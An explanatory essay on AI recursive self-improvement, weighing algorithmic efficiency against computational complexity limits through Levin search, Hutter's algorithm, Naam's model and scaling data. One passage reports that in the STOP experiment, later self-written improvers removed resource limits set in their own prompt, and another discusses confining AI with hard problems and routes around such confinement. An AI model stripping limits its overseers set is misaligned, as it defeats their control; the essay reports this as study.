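# Can AI systems improve themselves through more efficient algorithms, and do complexity limits stop them?

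## What efficiency, complexity and self-improvement mean here

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. The idea is about sixty years old, but for most of that time there was no system to try it on. AI systems now write much of the software that goes into their successors. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the AI company Anthropic said its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's merged code.

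One way an AI system might improve itself is to find an algorithm that does the same work with fewer arithmetic operations. Its operators could then use the computing power this saves to build a better successor without buying more chips. Researchers disagree about how much improvement this could produce, partly over the evidence and partly because "complexity" and "improvement" each have two quite different meanings.

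### Training, compute and efficiency

A modern AI model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. To set them, a training program gives the model examples, such as passages of text with the next word hidden, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this until the error is low enough or the budget runs out.

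The optimiser is the algorithm that decides how to change the model's parameters at each training step. The simplest one in common use, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of examples, calculates the slope of the error with respect to each parameter, and moves each parameter downhill in proportion to its slope. Adam, a popular alternative, keeps running averages of past slopes and gives each parameter its own step size. A better optimiser reaches the same error in fewer steps without requiring a larger model or a different design.

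Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines algorithmic efficiency as the compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance, so efficiency rises as the compute needed falls. The report treats a gain in efficiency as equivalent to owning more hardware, because a fixed stock of chips running improved algorithms does the work of a larger stock running the old ones.

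Researchers compare two training methods using the compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this gain as f(C), where an old training algorithm needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new one needs C/f(C) to reach the same level. If the old algorithm needs 10²¹ operations and the new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is 10. "Algorithm" here includes the design of the network, the optimiser, and the way developers divide a budget between a bigger model and more training data.

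The gain is a function of C because it can vary with the compute budget. A method might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 5 on a small test run and by a factor of 50 on a very large one, which makes its gain scale-dependent. A single number, such as one earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain for language models between 2012 and 2023, therefore means little without the amount of compute it refers to.

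### Two meanings of complexity

The computational complexity of a problem is how the time or memory needed to solve it grows as the input gets larger. The description length of an object is the length of the shortest program that specifies it, and this is the sense in which one machine is more complex than another. No procedure can find the shortest program for every object, so in practice people count lines of code or working parts.

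A faster program can also be shorter. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n one by one needs about n additions. A program that uses the formula n(n+1)/2 is shorter and needs only one addition, one multiplication and one division, however large n is. In other cases the faster program is longer. A program that sorts a list by trying every order takes only a few lines, but twenty items have more than two billion billion orders. Merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them, takes more lines but sorts a million items within seconds.

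A proof that a problem takes a long time to solve does not by itself imply that a better problem-solver needs a more elaborate design, and a simple design is not necessarily fast.

The parameters of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, while the code that trains it may be fairly short. If training is exactly repeatable, the code, data and random seed together specify the model, so its description length cannot be much greater than their combined length. When people claim that AI could improve through simpler methods, they usually mean the training code rather than the parameters.

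### Growth rates, hard problems and lower bounds

Computer scientists write n for the size of a problem, such as the number of items to sort or cities on a route. If the running time grows as n, doubling the size doubles the time. If it grows as n², doubling the size quadruples the time. If it grows as 2ⁿ, adding just one unit doubles the time, and adding a few dozen makes an easy problem practically impossible to solve.

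These comparisons leave out constant factors, the multipliers in a running time that do not depend on n. This is sensible for very large n but can mislead for the input sizes people actually have. For example, a method that takes 1,000n steps is slower than one that takes n² steps until n passes 1,000. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that careful code and specialised chips can shorten running times by several orders of magnitude without changing the growth rate.

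Growth rates also usually describe the worst case, the input of size n that takes longest. The average case can be very different. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, takes about n² steps on its worst inputs, whereas merge sort never takes more than about n log n. Programmers often choose quicksort anyway, because such inputs are rare unless an adversary supplies them, and quicksort is usually faster on ordinary inputs.

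P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in a time no greater than a fixed power of n, the formal stand-in for "quickly". NP is the class in which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can be painstaking to fill in but takes seconds to check. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast exact method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. Nobody knows of a fast exact method that solves an NP-hard problem in all cases.

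Nobody has proved that none exists, either. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) dates the question of whether P equals NP to 1971, and it was still open at the end of November 2026. Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP. Basu and Sabin note that even if the two are equal, this may not give anyone a usable shortcut, because a running time of n¹⁰⁰ counts as quick by the definition but is useless on any real machine.

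A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm of a stated kind can solve a problem in fewer than some number of steps. It does not limit algorithms of other kinds. For example, any method that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs about n log n comparisons in the worst case. Radix sort is not subject to that bound because it reads the digits of the numbers instead of comparing them, and for numbers of fixed length its running time grows only in proportion to n.

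Many other lower bounds rest on conjectures, and a major one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, was refuted in October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be assigned values that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition mentions at most three variables. The obvious method tries all 2ⁿ assignments. The hypothesis held that the exponent must always grow in proportion to n, but algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic achieved an exponent that grows very slightly more slowly. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, estimate that hundreds if not thousands of published lower bounds relied on the hypothesis. They show that many of these bounds still hold, with slightly weaker exponents, under a conjecture from 1990 that remains plausible.

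The same episode is an extreme example of how a better growth rate can fail to help in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before the new method overtakes the best existing ones. No algorithm built on the same grid scheme can beat them on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. That number has some 1,800 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the improved growth rate gives no speedup on any problem that anyone could write down.

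### What a 1,000-fold gain buys

Suppose a computer has enough resources to run 10¹² steps on a task. If a better method cuts the resources needed for each step by a factor of 1,000, the computer can run 10¹⁵ steps with the same total. How much larger a problem can it then solve?

| Cost of a problem of size n | Largest size before | Largest size after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10¹² | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 times larger |
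| n² | 1 million | about 32 million | about 32 times larger |
| n³ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | 39 | 49 | 10 units larger |

For n², a 1,000-fold gain multiplies the size by the square root of 1,000. For 2ⁿ, it adds the base-2 logarithm of 1,000, which is just under 10, and each further 1,000-fold gain would add only about 10 more. Anyone who thinks intelligence consists of solving problems like those in the bottom row has good reason to expect little from efficiency.

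However, the table assumes that the gain is a constant factor. An algorithm with a lower growth rate moves the task to a different row. Replacing an n² method with an n log n one saves a factor of about 100 on a thousand items and about 50,000 on a million. A scale-dependent gain in training is the same phenomenon. The table also measures problem size, not the value of solving a larger problem. Ten more units could mean seeing ten more moves ahead in a contest, which might decide the contest or make no difference.

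### From better machines to better improvers

I. J. Good gave the classic argument that machines could improve machine intelligence. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

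The argument establishes that successive machines would get better, but not by how much. The gains may shrink if each improvement is harder to find than the last, and working out whether they do requires a model of growth. Good offered one guess about returns. He thought it fairly probable that, if a machine of ordinary human ability were possible, one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent, but he gave no derivation.

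*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes Good's idea as a feedback process in technological development, which can involve AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres together. Self-improvement in this sense does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. Salvaggio reasonably asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. The most workable answer is the whole group of people, software and hardware that produces the next system, as long as we state openly how much of the work humans do.

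The term itself came later. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with defining it in the 2000s as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at tasks. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. A model that revises a draft answer improves only that answer, while one that trains on its own past successes makes a lasting improvement to itself but may leave the Improver unchanged.

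Suppose an AI system discovers an optimiser that halves the compute needed for training. If the search for the next optimiser then goes on as before, the improvement is a one-off, however valuable. It becomes recursive if the saved compute allows twice as many trial runs in that search, or if the optimiser yields a model that is better at inventing optimisers, so that the next halving takes less work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses essentially this criterion, and also requires such gains to continue across a sequence of systems. Faster yearly progress is weaker evidence, because a field can speed up by adding researchers even while each advance takes more effort than the last.

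The evidence for recursive self-improvement is thin. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. The studies they cover do not establish that this process reliably accelerates.

There are three competing views of AI self-improvement. The first is that AI systems can improve themselves by finding better training algorithms and simpler methods that do the same work with less compute. The second is that the problems an intelligent system must solve are computationally hard, so extra intelligence helps little. The third is that greater efficiency makes a system faster but not more intelligent.

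## The case for self-improvement through better and simpler algorithms

The view that AI systems can improve by finding more efficient algorithms rests on the claims that the algorithms in use are far from the best possible and that a better one is often no more complex than the one it replaces. If both are true, a system can improve by finding and removing wasted computation in what it already does, without a more complex design.

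AI companies now make this argument to investors. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published a transcript of parts of a video that Anthropic made for its stock market listing in November 2026. In it, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown is making a sales pitch, but he states the view clearly. He says that "compute multipliers" (another name for compute-equivalent gains) stack, and he expects Claude to discover them "entirely by itself" in time, so that their number grows faster and faster.

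### Waste in ordinary code

In *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives several examples from his own programming work. As a student, he wrote a simulation of a chemical reaction in Python, and his professor advised him to book time on a supercomputer. He spent three days rewriting the simulation in C, which runs much closer to the hardware. The new version was about a hundred times faster and gave him usable results on a laptop in an hour.

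A more dramatic case came from a widely used machine-learning library. One of its programs guessed at translations by counting how often each French word appeared opposite each English word in paired sentences. It looked for each of about 900 million possible word pairs in all 100,000 sentences, a total of 90 trillion checks. Wentworth reordered the loops so that the program went through the sentences and counted only the word pairs in them. That took about 10 million operations, roughly 9 million times fewer. The program had been too slow to finish before his class assignment was due, but after the change it ran in under a second.

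He also improved a published Facebook algorithm for estimating how close people are to their friends, cutting it from n⁴ steps to n². For someone with 500 friends, the new version is 250,000 times faster. Wentworth's rule of thumb is that a better growth rate either is useless in practice or speeds up the algorithm by a factor of a thousand or more.

These cases support the claim about waste better than the claim about simplicity. Swapping the loops added no lines, but getting the full benefit also required a more compact way to store the counts. Another of his examples, inverting a large matrix whose entries are mostly zero, took algebra that few programmers know, so a short algorithm can still be hard to find.

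Wentworth acknowledges that his stories do not justify high confidence. They are memorable successes, and engineers at AI companies presumably check their training code more closely than anyone had checked that translation program. But he points out that the faults he fixed were in popular software. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2020, in his view without any breakthrough in growth rates.

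### Simple methods that overtook elaborate ones

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where he works.

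Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not raise a factory's output. He held that most of what makes humans capable is outside their heads, in books, tools and other people.

Yudkowsky's best counterexample is the game of Go. Human masters learn from recorded games and from stronger players, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo also started from recorded games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and reached a level far above any human after three days of playing against itself. It had a much simpler architecture and used none of AlphaGo's precomputed features.

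AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a simpler design can be much stronger. It is weaker evidence for self-improvement, because it was designed by DeepMind's researchers, not by AlphaGo. Go also has exact rules and a definite winner, so the program could generate unlimited practice games using only compute. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and scientific reasoning, but Chollet's point still applies wherever practice requires slow experiments in the physical world.

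Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the actual world is full of patterns, unlike a random draw from all possible problems. His example was Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance that a coin lands heads, after M heads and N tails, as (M+1)/(M+N+2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, the estimate is about two-thirds. The rule fits on one line, yet its estimate approaches the true bias of any coin, and on a fair coin it soon does about as well as guessing. The reply is convincing because nobody needs the kind of method the theorem rules out, one that works in every conceivable world.

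Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagreed about limits. Chollet expected bottlenecks to hold any self-improving system to roughly linear progress. Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning "bounded, therefore harmless" and replied that a supernova's heat is also finite, but still dangerous. He is right that we can't infer how high a limit is from the fact that it exists, but we can't infer it from the Go example either.

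Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), made the broadest historical argument for simple methods in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, made quick gains, and then lost to general methods that could take advantage of more compute. In chess, deep search beat programs built around human strategy. In speech recognition, statistical learning beat hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

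Sutton's history is clearer evidence for simple algorithms than for efficient ones. The general methods won because computing kept getting cheaper, and hand-built systems were often better when the amount of compute was small and fixed. Wentworth thinks some readers misread Sutton when they conclude that progress comes from running crude algorithms with huge amounts of compute. Search and learning each include many algorithms, and an efficient one can be as simple as a wasteful one. More efficient algorithms also have much the same effect as cheaper chips, so they help create the conditions in which Sutton's general methods do best.

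### Short programs with nearly the best growth rate

Computer science has a formal version of the claim that a simple program can match the best one. Leonid Levin, a founder of the theory of NP problems, considered search problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as factoring a large number. In his 1973 paper *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, he stated that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and a small added term.

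The algorithm, now called Levin search, works by trying every program. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, sets out a version that runs on an ordinary computer:

1. Set a time budget, t, of two steps.
2. Go through all programs up to log₂ t bits long, and run each program of l bits for t × 2⁻ˡ steps. Short programs therefore get more time.
3. Check whatever each program outputs, and stop if it solves the problem.
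4. If nothing has worked, double t and go back to step 2.

With a suitable encoding, the programs' shares add up to no more than the budget t. The budget doubles each round, so all the rounds together take less than twice as long as the last one. Suppose the best program for the problem is l bits long and needs T steps, including checking its answer. That program gets enough time once the budget reaches 2ˡ × T, so Levin search finishes within a small multiple of that many steps.

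The factor 2ˡ depends on the length of the best program, not on the size of the problem. If the best method takes n² steps, Levin search also takes a number of steps proportional to n², even if nobody has discovered that method. Levin search can be written in a few lines, and its growth rate is already as good as that of any method anyone will invent for these problems.

In practice it is useless for all but tiny programs. If the best program is 100 bits long, about the length of a twelve-letter word, the factor is roughly 10³⁰. A machine performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years, even if the best program finished in a single step. For a 1,000-bit program, which is still very short, the factor has 302 digits.

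Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removed the large multiplying factor and extended the idea to problems whose answers are not quick to check. Marcus Hutter's algorithm starts from a precise specification of the problem, or from a slow program that solves it, and runs three processes side by side:

- Process A, with 10% of the time, works through all possible proofs in a formal logical system. When it finds a proof that some program always gives the right answer within a certain time bound, it adds that program and its bound to a list.
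- Process B, with another 10%, calculates the time bounds on the list for the input at hand and picks out the program with the lowest.
- Process C, with the remaining 80%, runs the current best program for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, moving to a better program whenever B finds one, until a program finishes.

For an input x, Hutter's algorithm takes time at most 5·t(x) + d·s(x) + c. Here t(x) is the proven time bound of any correct program, including the best one, s(x) is the time needed to calculate that bound, and c and d do not depend on x. For example, the schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and a method from 1969 takes a constant multiple of n^2.81. If there is an undiscovered method that takes n² log n steps, and a proof that it works, Hutter's algorithm already comes within a factor of five of its running time on large enough matrices.

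Most of the running time comes from c, which roughly doubles with each extra bit in the proof. A proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, makes c larger than 10³⁰⁰ steps. The algorithm can save its progress so that it runs these steps only once, but no computer could finish them.

Hutter also concluded that, among the programs that provably compute a given function, one is both nearly the shortest and, apart from the factor of five and the added costs, as fast as any. A longer program can save a fixed amount of work but cannot make the running time grow more slowly as inputs get larger. Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and longer ones. Hutter's result avoids this by ignoring programs that lack a proof.

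In *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the same approach to self-improvement. He described a system that searches through proofs, as Hutter's algorithm does, and changes its own code once it can prove that the change would help.

These results show that a simple algorithm can achieve the best growth rate by doing all the discovery when it runs. The algorithms people use are longer because someone has already done the search and written down the answer. The practical problem for an AI system trying to improve itself is therefore to reduce the computation the search requires.

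### Can a system build something more complex than itself?

One objection is that a system working alone cannot find better algorithms, because no program can produce anything more complex than itself. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a mailing list post from June 2008, the programmer Matt Mahoney asked whether anyone had a model of self-improvement without outside help, which ruled out both outside information and evolution under a fitness test that the agents had not chosen. He later built his own model. *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, describes it as a series of programs, each of which writes the next and scores higher on some fixed goal than the one before.

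Mahoney proved that the description length of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The first program, the number n, and an instruction to run the series that far are enough to specify the nth program. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so after a billion generations the latest program can contain only about 30 bits more than the first. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge.

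A machine can sometimes output a more complex machine, so the popular version of the objection, that it never can, is slightly wrong. Peter de Blanc gave an example on the same mailing list, quoted in McCabe (2008). In it, a machine copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in its memory. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so some descendants must be more complex. But this increase comes only from the growing number, so it is consistent with Mahoney's bound.

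The bound is correct, but it limits description length, which is a poor measure of ability. Yudkowsky points out in *Complexity and Intelligence* that adding random bits to a system would also raise its description length. The better program is often the shorter one. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov Complexity and Recursive Self Improvement* gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred measurements of the ball's path and draws straight lines between them. Another stores the ball's starting position, its velocity and the strength of gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program needs less information and predicts the path more accurately.

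Description length also does not measure computing time. Another commenter compares the Go program AlphaZero after one game of practice with the same program after 10²⁰ games. The two have almost the same description length, since their code differs only in the number of games to play, but only the second can already play well. Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction also leaves out computing time. He argues that a program that cannot solve a problem cannot rewrite itself into one that can, because the rewriting would count as part of its own solution. This is true given unlimited time, but it does not rule out a program turning itself into one that solves in an hour what used to take a century.

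The bound does especially little to restrict improvement through better algorithms. An optimiser such as Adam or the newer Muon takes perhaps a few dozen lines of code, far less than the systems that might search for its replacement, and any algorithm that short is well within the limit.

The objection is right that a closed system cannot learn facts about the world by reasoning alone. If someone tosses a coin and hides it, no successor that an AI system designs can work out how it landed. But real AI systems are not closed, because they train on text and images that people produced, and they can read more or run experiments. Access to outside data matters even for improving training algorithms, since how well an algorithm works depends on the data it learns from. Each trial run on real data therefore gives the system information that it could not have worked out from its own code.

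### Is the right program too hard to find?

An opposite objection is that a short, capable program may exist, but no one is likely to be able to find it. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats designing a general AI as an optimisation problem, a search among all programs for one that scores high on a measure of intelligence. Its author conjectures that the difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the program.

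Evolution appears to refute this, since it used limited resources to produce humans. The author answers that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. In a large enough universe, intelligence would arise somewhere even if the odds were tiny, and only the places where it arose would have anyone to observe it. On this view, engineers could not create intelligence from scratch and would have to copy the hard part from the human brain.

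The conjecture has no proof, and the author later called the treatment of luck "unforgivably oversimplified". Commenters objected that designers need a good program, not the best one, and that many problems that are very hard to solve exactly have good approximate solutions. Another commenter noted that every human brain grows reliably from a few tens of thousands of genes. That suggests a compact recipe exists, but the post's claim was about finding one. The author also cited theorem proving as something narrow AI could not do well, but AI systems have since produced original proofs.

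The most important reply is that the search need not start from nothing. According to Chedid, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff made this point about Levin search in 1985. A system that keeps its earlier solutions can write a new program as a list of references to them, which makes the program much shorter. Suppose a solution is 1,000 bits long when written from scratch, but the system can assemble it from five items in a library of about a thousand. Each reference takes 10 bits, so the new description is about 50 bits long. The factor that multiplies the search time falls from a number with 302 digits to about 10¹⁵, which is large but within reach of a modern data centre if each trial takes little computation. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver later turned this idea into an algorithm that works through a series of tasks and reuses its earlier solutions.

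In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025), two researchers at Amazon, extend the theory to language models. For tasks where a program can check each answer, they prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speedup from past data equals the information the data shares with the solution, so each shared bit can halve the search time. They also prove that the complexity of the process that generated the data caps this speedup, so a learner can gain the most from a complex source. This qualifies the case for simplicity, because the training code can be short but the trained model has to hold a great deal of detail to solve tasks quickly.

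An AI system looking for a better training algorithm today starts with a working algorithm and the published literature. The difficulty of the search depends on how far the next improvement is from that starting point. If the improvement consists of 30 yes-or-no design choices, blind search would need about a billion trials, and a system with good judgement would need far fewer. The objection based on complexity limits would become much stronger again if good judgement turned out to be rare and each trial required an expensive training run.

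### A simple improver that rewrote itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), at Microsoft and Stanford, tested a small version of this kind of guided search in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They wrote a short program, called an improver, that takes another program and a way to score it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve, and repeated the process with the result. They scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to a test task.

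The task was to find a hidden pattern in strings of 10 bits, some with wrong labels. With GPT-4 as the language model, average performance rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it fell. The researchers then took one of the better improvers and tried it on five tasks it had not been developed on:

| Task | Original improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| String puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
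| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maximum cut (splitting a network in two) | 587.2 | 742.7 |
| Hidden pattern without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |

Higher is better in every row. The gains carried over to new tasks, but their size varied widely, and the researchers had picked a strong improver for the comparison. The language model never changed, so the loop could improve how the system used the model's ability but could not add to that ability. Zelikman and colleagues say this is not full recursive self-improvement.

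The experiment also did not show algorithms getting simpler. GPT-4 proposed strategies such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which are more elaborate than the original strategy of asking several times and keeping the best answer. The reliability of the loop also depended on its scoring. When the researchers put resource limits in the improver's own prompt, later versions of the improver removed those limits.

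By 2026 AI companies were using their models to help build the next ones, so the self-improvement loop now changed the language model itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. It adds that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without humans, and that this outcome is not inevitable. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, and the Japanese company Sakana AI set up a laboratory devoted to it. The same article quotes Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who thinks shortages of data and compute are obstacles to it.

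## The case that computational complexity limits self-improvement

Even if AI systems find better algorithms, computational complexity may limit how much those algorithms help. If the problems that matter get exponentially harder as they get larger, even a huge gain in efficiency lets a system solve only slightly larger ones. Designing a more intelligent system may itself be one of those problems, in which case each round of self-improvement would achieve less than the one before.

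### The argument from hardness

An early version of this argument appeared in August 2005 on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. Phil Goetz had suggested that people could stop a dangerous AI from outthinking them by giving it a tenth or a hundredth of a human's computing power, because more abstract reasoning takes exponentially more computation. Chris Paget answered that an AI might optimise itself until it needed very little computing power. Mikko Särelä replied that Paget was assuming the AI's problems have fast solutions, whereas many of the most interesting ones are NP-hard. He left open how hard it is to improve an AI and acknowledged that good approximate methods would weaken his point.

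The computer scientist Toby Walsh made the same objection more generally in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but not runaway growth. Even exponential growth in computing power cannot keep up with an algorithm whose running time grows faster than exponentially, and no amount of computing power solves an undecidable problem, which no program can answer correctly in every case. Walsh anticipated the reply that AI systems use heuristics, rules of thumb that often work well on problems that are intractable in the worst case. He argued that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence could not find good approximate solutions to some classes of problems.

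Keith Adams (2026) makes this case most forcefully in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. Adams, who worked on starting Facebook's AI research lab, argues that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because the word has no technical definition. Hardness has one, and a hardness result applies to every possible program, however clever its author. Cryptographers already rely on hardness to design codes that an attacker can break only by solving a hard problem. Adams thinks engineers could confine AI systems in a similar way, and that naturally occurring hard problems will limit these systems even if nobody tries to confine them.

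Adams is right that hardness results are more general than any theory of intelligence can be, because we can apply them without guessing what a future AI will be like. But they also apply to humans, so we can't use them to predict which of two solvers will do better. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson making this point. Aaronson writes that to defeat humanity, robots would need only better "imperfect heuristics" than the ones evolution gave us, not fast solutions to every NP problem.

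Cryptography is also a less reassuring model than Adams suggests, because hard problems can contain an AI only if it has no way around them. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency gets at encrypted messages without solving the hard problem that protects them. It has intercepted computers in the post to implant bugs, stolen private keys and tapped the cables between data centres.

### Naam's model

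In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam tried to calculate how much self-improvement would slow down. He published the essay and a mathematical sequel, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog around the start of 2014.

He started with chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began. Yet a perfect model of a molecule requires solving the Schrödinger equation exactly, which is still infeasible for systems with more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations, and the running time of even the fastest grows as the square of the system's size.

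Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence I takes I² units of effort, and that a designer of intelligence I can supply I units. If the whole team that built an AI has intelligence 1 and the AI is twice as intelligent, the AI can supply 2 units, enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41. That is only about 70% of the AI's own level, and Naam concluded that this was "not escape velocity".

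As Gwern points out, the result makes no sense, because the AI could copy itself and get an equally intelligent successor with almost no effort. Naam has since updated the essay's figures. The AI now designs a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, which designs one 19% more intelligent than itself, and the series levels off at double the first AI's intelligence.

The sequel contains a rule that reproduces these figures. A reader, Paul Baumbart, had charted the model with "intelligence" defined as the ability to do AI research, and had assumed that a designer of level 1 can create a mind of level 2. If difficulty is squared, that mind costs 4 units, so a designer of level I must be able to supply 4I units. Its successor then reaches level √(4I). The same assumption gives a rule for any other kind of difficulty:

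| Designer | Cost grows as I | Cost grows as I² | Cost grows as eᴵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 4 | 2.83 | 2.69 |
| Third AI | 8 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| Fourth AI | 16 | 3.67 | 3.10 |
| Fifth AI | 32 | 3.83 | 3.13 |
| Limit | none | 4 | about 3.15 |

Naam concluded from such calculations that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. In Walsh's simpler example, each generation improves by half as much as the last, so a system can improve itself forever without exceeding double its original intelligence.

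The arithmetic is correct, but the limit depends heavily on the exponent. If the work required grows as I^1.5, the limit is 8 times the level of the human team, and if it grows as I^1.1, the limit is 2,048 times. Even the limit of 4 means an AI four times as good at AI research as the entire organisation that built the first one. Gwern makes a related complaint about "escape velocity", pointing out that I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a singularity, did not require intelligence to grow without limit. They thought the singularity mattered because intelligence would stop growing somewhere above the human level.

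### Starting from scratch

Naam's ceiling also depends on the assumption that each AI in the table designs its successor from scratch, without using its predecessors' work. If design effort accumulates instead, the second AI's design draws on the 4 units already spent on the first plus 8 new ones. The total of 12 is enough for a mind of level 3.46, and later generations reach 5.09, 6.80 and 8.57. The level keeps rising by nearly 2 per generation, without limit, even though difficulty still grows with the square of the level.

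So diminishing returns alone do not imply a ceiling. With squared difficulty and accumulated effort, they imply steady progress that never speeds up, which still counts against an explosion. This is a more defensible version of Naam's conclusion.

The computer scientist Ed Felten reached a similar result in January 2018, on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. He noted that the best chess programs had gained Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength, at a nearly constant rate for over 30 years, while computing capacity and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially. If designing machines is like chess, so that the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of the designer's intelligence, then intelligence after time T grows roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten had studied complexity theory and found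 this assumption "very plausible", though he did not claim to know it was true. He thought the burden of proof was on those who predict an explosion.

Naam also gave a real example of a feedback loop. Intel employs tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which help design the next generation. That loop has helped drive Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but each doubling has taken roughly the same time.

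This is good evidence that a system can improve its own tools for decades without taking off. But it fits Naam's model badly, since squared difficulty would have stopped Intel after a few generations. Särelä had already attributed the continued doublings to growing effort, with each new generation of chips taking more computer time and far more human brainpower than the last. He argued that if the difficulty of design and the effort available for it grow at the same rate, the result is ordinary exponential growth. Intel's engineers also did not become more intelligent as its chips improved, so the loop ran through only part of the design process, unlike the loop for an AI that could do all of the work.

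### How fast do returns diminish?

The best measurements of Felten's pattern come from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, who collected historical data on computing power and performance in five fields:

| Field | Gain associated with 10 times more computing |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Three-day weather forecasts | one-third of a degree |
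| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy score |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points in drilling success |

In each field, performance rose by a fixed amount each time computing power grew by a fixed factor. The chess data run from 1957 to 2019, and the gain is close to the 200 points that IBM's Deep Blue engineers assumed when they planned the hardware to beat Garry Kasparov.

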